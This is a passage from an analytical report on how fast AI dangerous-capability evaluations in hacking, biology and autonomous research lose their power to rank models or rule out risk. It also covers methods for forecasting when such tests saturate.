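| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. No person or AI was watching the network and responding to alarms. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several more caveats from the technical report: one Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.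 A wrongly configured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them.

All of this weakens the inference from "solved Zero Energy" to "could break into a well-defended company". The router error weakens it most, because it removed one of the obstacles that AISI had built the range to test. But none of it makes the range usable again for ruling out danger. A failure on an easier range is, if anything, more reassuring, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are stronger evidence of its limits than they would have been on the network AISI meant to build. The successes also don't show the most that the models can do. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's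 rating of both Astra models as Critical for hacking.

### Shelf lives compared

In the table below, a dash means that there is no reliable date.

| Test | First use | First notable result | Rule-out power lost | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | 12.5% in 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 | February 2026 |
| AISI's narrow suite | – | First expert-level success, April 2025 | By April 2026 | May 2026 for tasks of eight hours or more |
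| ExploitBench | By May 2026 | May 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Before April 2026 | 16 of 32 steps | April 2026 | Not at 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | By April 2026 | – | May 2026 | Not at 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | By November 2026 | Solved in every run | At first use | At first use |

Cybench could rank models for 18 months and ExploitBench for about four, while Zero Energy never could, judging by success rates. These figures are a weak basis for a trend because they come from three different kinds of test (a public puzzle set, a test of one kind of software and a simulated company) and leave out the tests that haven't saturated yet. The testing company Irregular has several of those. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on short network-attack tasks but only 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against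 fully hardened targets. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of complete multi-stage attacks, Doroshenko reported that the best average was 36.7% in June 2026, and Astra later reached 59%. So a hacking test can still outlast one generation of models, at least if it covers things they are bad at.

A starting score of zero is a poor predictor of how long a test will last. Cybench lasted a year and a half even though models could already solve an eighth of it when it came out. GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve the Zero Energy range at all, but the next models solved it every time. GPT-6 Astra had been public since September, so a model able to solve the range probably existed before the range was ready.

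Some simple arithmetic shows why a pass-or-fail range can go so quickly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model must complete all of them, and it has the same independent chance q of getting through each one. It finishes with probability q^32:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would usually fail all ten of its attempts, and one at 99% would usually pass about seven. The range is mostly useful for comparing models with success rates between those two, and a single new release can go from the lower rate to the higher. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to stall at particular ones. This can make the change even more sudden, because a model that gets past the one step that stopped its predecessors may complete the rest easily.

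Counting the steps a model completes gives some warning that a test is close to saturating. Opus 4.6, for example, got halfway through The Last Ones before any model finished it. A cyber range with no planted attack route is more realistic, but it has no fixed list of steps to count. Zero Energy's pass rate alone would have given no warning, because it stayed at zero and then jumped to one.

Time and cost are still informative after a test saturates. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of its predecessor's money and just over a third of its time, so the test can still rank models by how cheaply and quickly they break in. But it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Even before saturation, a run of zeros may only reflect weak elicitation. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that when the consultancy set 18 models to break into a live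 network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of supporting software closed the gap.

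## How long biology tests have lasted

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Three published tests came up most often, and the paper concluded that tests of this kind were "essentially entirely saturated". That was largely true of two of the three. The third, a set of virology questions, can still separate the best models, but models had already scored above its expert baseline when it came out.

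### WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

The oldest of the three is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024. Its multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them in biology, test hazardous knowledge, and it was meant partly for research on making models "unlearn" that knowledge. Ho and Berg thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. They judged the test largely saturated by June 2025, so it could rank the best models for 15 months at most.

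LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions on biology research from the non-profit FutureHouse, came out in July 2024. Developers paid most attention to its protocol questions, which require fixing an error inserted into a published laboratory procedure. Transformer reported that within two months OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on them, close to the roughly 79% that experts scored with internet access. Ho and Berg doubted that the questions measured much danger, because the errors were artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

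LAB-Bench has been called largely saturated, but some parts have held up better than others. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.3 scored 88% on questions about DNA sequences but only 50% on questions about the scientific literature. ProtoPilot, a system that adds tools to a language model, reached 77% on the literature questions. Much of the apparent headroom on those questions therefore came from testing models without tools.

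A successor, *LABBench2* (2026), appeared in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview nearly matched the experts. It replaces multiple choice with written answers and sets the tasks in more realistic contexts, according to *K-Bench* (2026). In the ProtoPilot comparison, the best score on the newer protocol questions was 63%.

The third test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025 and on which GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they often include a photograph. SecureBio tried to write them so that nobody could find the answers online. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, beating 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their fields, according to the forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk*. SecureBio's April 2025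 results also put older models above the virologists' average, including a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic treats a VCT score at or above the expert average as notable. By that standard, the test could not rule out dangerous capabilities even when it was first made public. It has been much better at ranking models, since its scores have risen slowly. o3 scored 43.8%, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, a rise of about 14 points. The best score on Cybench rose by 55 points in about six months.

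Trends in VCT scores are harder to interpret because developers run different versions of the test. OpenAI uses 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses a 279-question version but gives results for only the 107 text questions, leaving out the 172 that need images. A score on the text questions alone can't extend a trend that began on the full test.

### Private tests

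Models overtook experts on the UK AI Security Institute's biology tests even though the questions were private. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with doctorates scored about 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024. They passed experts at written troubleshooting in mid-2024 and began writing feasible laboratory procedures late that year. They did not pass experts at troubleshooting from images, which is closer to what someone at a laboratory bench would ask for, until mid-2025.

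Anthropic's safety documents show a similar process within one company. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published in May, used ten kinds of biology evidence, including LAB-Bench, the VCT, questions about bioweapons and long virology tasks. By the April 2026 document for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped every test that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It had also dropped one test because of doubts about its tasks and scoring, and replaced a "creative biology" test with red-teaming, in which experts probed the model.

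Three kinds of automated test remained for known biological weapons. Mythos Preview scored above the expert average on the VCT, and scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 on the first task, so the gain that crossed the threshold was only 0.02, which could easily be noise. Only the test on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders still gave some reassurance, because Mythos Preview could not reliably meet both of the test's requirements at once.

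Tests that give models tools have not lasted much longer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers practical jobs such as writing code for a laboratory robot. Anthropic and OpenAI were using its tasks in 2025, and by the time its creators described it publicly in June 2026, AI agents matched or exceeded the experts.

| Test | First use | Models level with experts | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | March 2024 | By June 2025 | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
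| LAB-Bench protocol questions | July 2024 | Nearly, in September 2024 | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| VCT | April 2025 | At publication or earlier | 57.4% in April 2026 |
| AISI open-ended questions | – | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above experts in 2025 |
| AISI written troubleshooting | – | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts in 2025 |
| AISI troubleshooting from images | – | Mid-2025 | – |
| ABC-Bench | By 2025 | By June 2026 | – |

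### Written questions and hands-on skill

These tests saturate quickly mainly because they are written, and language models are best at reading and answering text. Written tests are also the cheapest to run on every new model. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions make up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Results from these questions are also the easiest to compare between companies.

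People learn laboratory work largely by doing it. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where a beginner improves by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. The VCT is meant to capture some of this unwritten know-how. But when an expert turns know-how into a question with a right answer, it becomes a written problem that a model can solve without doing any lab work.

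Low human baselines are another reason. Experts got most of the questions wrong on both the VCT and the institute's open-ended set, so a model could beat them with a low score. If the threshold is the expert average, a test can lose its power to rule out dangerous capabilities years before it saturates, whereas on Cybench the two happened within a few months of each other.

### What a saturated biology test means

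The high scores may mean that the models know what an expert virologist knows, and that some amateurs could now use them to make a weapon. Or the tests may never have measured the danger, because the hard parts are handling cells, obtaining materials and getting into a suitable laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) described the existing studies as young and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

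Ho and Berg took a position between the two. They did not think the tests were strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons, but they agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule this out for Claude Opus 4, which the company had released with stricter safeguards as a precaution. They also thought sceptics could overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists don't generally rank it far above the other obstacles.

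More written questions can't settle whether high scores are a real warning, because models would score high either way. Laboratory trials could help. If the scores are a real warning, beginners with a model should complete more laboratory work than beginners with only the internet, and the gap should widen as models improve. If the tests don't measure the danger, the gap should stay small however high the scores go. If most of the internet-only group succeed, a lack of hands-on skill was never much of an obstacle.

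Laboratory trials can be inaccurate too. Ho and Berg point out that a trial can overstate the risk by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by stopping after a few weeks when a determined attacker would keep going.

### Laboratory trials

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought, though the pilot was too small and the procedures too easy to provide stronger evidence. Anthropic then helped to fund a much larger trial.

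*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks, which included measuring liquids, growing cells and producing a virus, were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

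The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance. It also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

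This result does not prove that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than four times the number who took part. Tracking intermediate steps gets more information from the same people, much as counting steps does on a cyber range.

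A computer-based study published the same month gave a very different result with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The sets included the VCT and LAB-Bench, so the study shows that beginners can get good test answers from a model, but not that those answers are useful in a lab. Even on these tests, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

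A later reanalysis casts some doubt on the view, which the two studies together seem to favour, that the tests never measured the danger. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task they looked at, participants first had to work out, on a computer, which pieces of DNA to join and how. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

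Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% compared with 21% for all 56. Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised the overall rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Nobody has shown what novices would achieve in the same laboratory with those models.

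The UK AI Security Institute has reported better results for novices. In its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no sample size or comparison with an internet-only group, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and success at growing cells.

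A serious problem with trials like these is that newer models can come out before the results do. Participants in the Active Site trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. The results came out on February 18, 2026, six months after the final session, when Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. The reanalysis took another nine months. Ho and Berg had suggested running laboratory trials about every six months, but this one took almost eight months from first session to publication, not counting design and recruitment.

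The trial also deliberately recruited beginners, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it can't rule out a larger benefit for people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

### Written trials and expert panels

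Trials that end with a written plan are quick enough to run before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having run such a trial, though Meta had run an earlier one for Llama 3. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, below the fivefold increase that Anthropic had set as its sign of significant added risk. But the internet-only group averaged 25%, as Ho and Berg pointed out, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible if scores were capped at 100%.

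The 2026 version was more demanding. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus, and graders checked for 18 errors that would each make it fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, so in April 2026 the trial could still help rule out dangerous capability. It is too small to rank models reliably. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though it could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three.

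By September, Anthropic no longer argued that its best model was below the lower of its two biology thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Much of the evidence for that judgement comes from experts who tried the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

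## How long autonomy tests have lasted

The best-known autonomy test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. In principle, the time horizon can keep rising as long as models improve. But METR can only measure it with tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and METR began to run out of those tasks in early 2026.

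### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

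P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. The number k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is 4 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

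The times humans take to complete the tasks are a large source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about these times. The time it takes for the best models' horizon to double never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon. That is a problem for safety decisions, because capability thresholds apply to individual models.

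Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

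### When models pass nearly every task

Suppose, as an invented example, that a suite's longest tasks are 20 tasks of eight hours each, and that k is 1. Setting the formula equal to the share of these tasks that a model solves gives H = 8 × (solved ÷ failed):

| Solved | Failed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 12 hours |
| 16 | 4 | 32 hours |
| 18 | 2 | 72 hours |
| 19 | 1 | 152 hours |
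| 20 | 0 | No finite value |

Solving a thirteenth task would add about 3 hours to the horizon, while solving a nineteenth would add 80. A single faulty task or lucky run can therefore change the result greatly. METR also has shorter tasks, which help determine the slope of the curve but provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

METR tried to prevent this problem by releasing Time Horizon 1.1 on January 29, 2026 (METR, 2026). The update expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though only five of those 31 had measured human times. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite (95% confidence interval: 170 to 729 minutes). METR acknowledged at the time that the suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do.

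Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy." Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

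If a safety framework set its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, the suite could show that Opus 4.5 was below it, because the upper limit for that model was about 12 hours. The suite could not show this for Opus 4.6, because the upper limit was 66 hours, even though the best estimate for that model was still far below 40. The best estimate slightly more than doubled between the two models, while the upper limit rose more than fivefold. A suite can therefore stop being able to show that models are below a threshold well before any model's estimated horizon reaches it.

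Choices about modelling and tasks that once mattered little also begin to change the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. The trend also depends on the tasks, since the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. A forecaster who relied on this curve would have had to shorten the doubling time by a fifth even though no new model had come out.

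METR (2026) already considered the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so Time Horizon 1.1 had lasted just over three months.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published its next suite on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of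 the designs useful.

Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Tests like these still leave room for higher scores, but people have to grade them, so they are slower to run and their scores depend on the grader.

It isn't clear how long the use of longer tasks will delay saturation. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up. Cotra suspects that many real projects lasting months are also bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then rise sharply, and a suite of 500-hour tasks might saturate soon after a suite of 80-hour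 ones. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

### RE-Bench

Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to measure how well AI can automate AI research. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or making code run faster on a graphics chip. The model receives working code and tries to improve it as much as it can. It scores 0 if it makes no improvement, 1 if it matches a baseline set by human experts, and above 1 if it beats that baseline.

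The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, according to Epoch AI, it was 1.13, for Gemini 3 Pro. The later score covers only five of the seven problems, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The later score may also understate progress, because nobody had reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

RE-Bench has a ceiling, because there are limits to how fast code can run and how far a model's errors can fall. Epoch AI gives estimated maximum scores of 1.25 to 2.53 for the seven problems, with an average of 1.82. For the five problems in Gemini's result, the average would be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Either way, the test could still rank models after they passed the experts.

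RE-Bench could be used to rule out expert-level research engineering for a shorter time, about a year at most. A score of 0.61 supports an argument that a model can't match experts, but a score of 1.13 doesn't. A high score is only weak evidence that a model could automate AI research, because the benchmark's problems give clear, quick feedback and involve far less code than a real research project.

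### Developers' tests for automated AI research

Anthropic's automated tests can no longer rule out this ability, because Claude Opus 4.6 saturated them in February 2026. The company then surveyed its own researchers instead. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. It also reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

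The pace of development can't saturate in the way a set of tasks can, but outsiders have trouble checking it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This need not contradict Anthropic's September finding, which concerned an earlier date and only the part of the speed-up that AI had caused. METR's range was also too wide to show whether a model had crossed a threshold set at a factor of two.

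OpenAI's test on 41 research bugs has lasted better. In September 2026 it could still support an argument that GPT-6 Astra was not High in AI self-improvement. It may not do so for long, because Astra scored 78%, leaving only nine bugs unsolved.

Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The same contest provided much of the evidence when METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

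Research judgement is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experienced researchers'. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Models still have room to improve on this test, but it can't measure judgement better than the researchers' own, because a model would lose points for being right when they were wrong.

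### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tries to measure research judgement by its results. It has eight private research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

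The comparison group was 24 human experts with relevant research experience, many from leading AI companies. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and computing budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is

(computing time the expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (computing time the model needed to reach the same score)

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best expert attempts, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

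The same runs give two different rates of progress. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration. One likely reason is that progress on a task slows towards the end, so a researcher who is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. A forecast based on the compute multiplier would predict that models will soon be far ahead of people, while one based on final results would predict much slower progress.

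TasteVal probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because its tasks have quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature.

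### Scales without a fixed top

RE-Bench and TasteVal can still rank models after they have all overtaken the experts, because one model can produce a better result than another or reach the same result sooner. A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to any two models that solve every task. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose best achievable score is far above an expert's, and for most of these tasks the data set a theoretical limit on the score.

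The human comparison stops distinguishing between models sooner. An expert's record on a TasteVal task ends at the expert's best score, so nobody knows how long the expert would have needed to reach a higher one. If two models both pass that score after 10 hours, they get the same multiplier against the expert, even if one later scores much higher.

Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by comparing the newest models with an older one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human terms. If a new model is three times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient as the expert, the new model gets a multiplier of 4.5. But the comparison may use scores no expert reached, so the conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the expert would stay the same at those scores. Each further reference model would add another such assumption.

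METR has also begun to compare models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a piece of training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is a useful way to rank models, but because no group worked unaided, it can't show how close either model is to replacing a researcher. Evaluators could extend the human baseline by giving experts more time or hiring teams of them, but this would cost much more.

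### Shelf lives compared

The 40-hour threshold in this table is the invented one from above.

| Test | First use | Rule-out power lost | Power to rank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first time horizon suite | March 2025 | Not by January 2026, for 40 hours | Replaced in January 2026 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | February 2026, for 40 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours by May 2026 |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | By the end of 2025, for matching experts | Best score 1.13, ceiling about 1.8 |
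| Anthropic's automated AI research tests | – | February 2026 | Saturated in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's 41 research bugs | – | Not by September 2026 | Best score 78% in September 2026 |
| TasteVal | October 2026 | At publication, for matching experts | Still ranks the best models |

RE-Bench could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities after about a year, slightly sooner than Cybench. Models had already passed the expert baselines of TasteVal and the Virology Capabilities Test when those tests came out. Results on cyber ranges can go from complete failure to complete success with one new model. A time horizon suite gives a little more warning, because its confidence intervals widen upward before models solve every task.

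## Methods for forecasting a saturation date

The shelf lives in the last three sections range from zero to 18 months, which is too wide to plan by. The simplest forecasting method uses only the shelf lives of past tests. More demanding methods also use the test's own scores, scores on other tests, task lengths or forecasters' judgement.

### Lifespans of earlier tests

A base rate needs only the start and end dates of similar tests. The median lifespan calculated from these dates leaves out many of the longest-lived tests, because tests that haven't saturated yet have no end date.

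Five tests from the previous sections can no longer rank the best models. Zero Energy lasted 0 months, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 about 3, ExploitBench 4, WMDP at most 15, and Cybench 18, so the median is 4 months. Three others could still rank models as of the latest reports: TasteVal after 2 months, RE-Bench after 13, and the Virology Capabilities Test after 17.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the Kaplan–Meier method deals with it. At each age at which a test saturated, one takes the share of tests still under observation that survived that age, then multiplies the shares together:

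S(t) = product of (1 − saturated at that age ÷ still under observation at that age)

For these eight tests, the share surviving past 4 months is 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 58%. The share surviving past 15 months is 58% × 2/3 = 39%. The median lifespan is therefore 15 months, almost four times the first answer.

The 15-month estimate assumes that the next test will resemble the earlier ones. It is probably too long for a test launched now, because the three shortest-lived tests all came out in 2026. A test's age alone doesn't help much in predicting saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found an average saturation index of 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old and 0.52 for those between two and five.

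The largest historical survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The survey is useful mainly for showing how best scores change over time. It classified 1,079 records of best scores, each with at least five entries over at least a year. In 460 the best score grew fairly steadily, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat before jumping. The last pattern, found in more than a fifth of the records, is the hardest to forecast from scores.

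### Fitting a curve to the best score

If a test already has several record scores, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and read off the date at which it nears the ceiling. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the date when the score reaches half of L, and k sets the speed.

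Early scores barely constrain a logistic curve's ceiling, L, or its midpoint, m. While the score is low, the curve is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Doubling L and moving m later by ln(2)/k leaves that expression unchanged, so the same early scores fit a test that will level off at 50% and one that will level off at 100%. METR gives this as a reason not to fit logistic curves to time horizons while growth shows no sign of slowing, since small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

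Knowing the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test has 40 tasks and a ceiling of 100%, and the best model solved two tasks six months ago. The forecast for reaching 90% depends heavily on whether today's best model solves three, four or five:

| Tasks solved now | Months until 90% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 65 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 5 | 25 |

One task passed or failed by luck changes the date by years, but the same error matters much less in the middle of the curve. If the best score had risen from 16 tasks to 23 in six months, the forecast would be 16 months, and one task more or fewer would make it 13 or 20 months. If every model scores zero on a test, there is no curve to fit.

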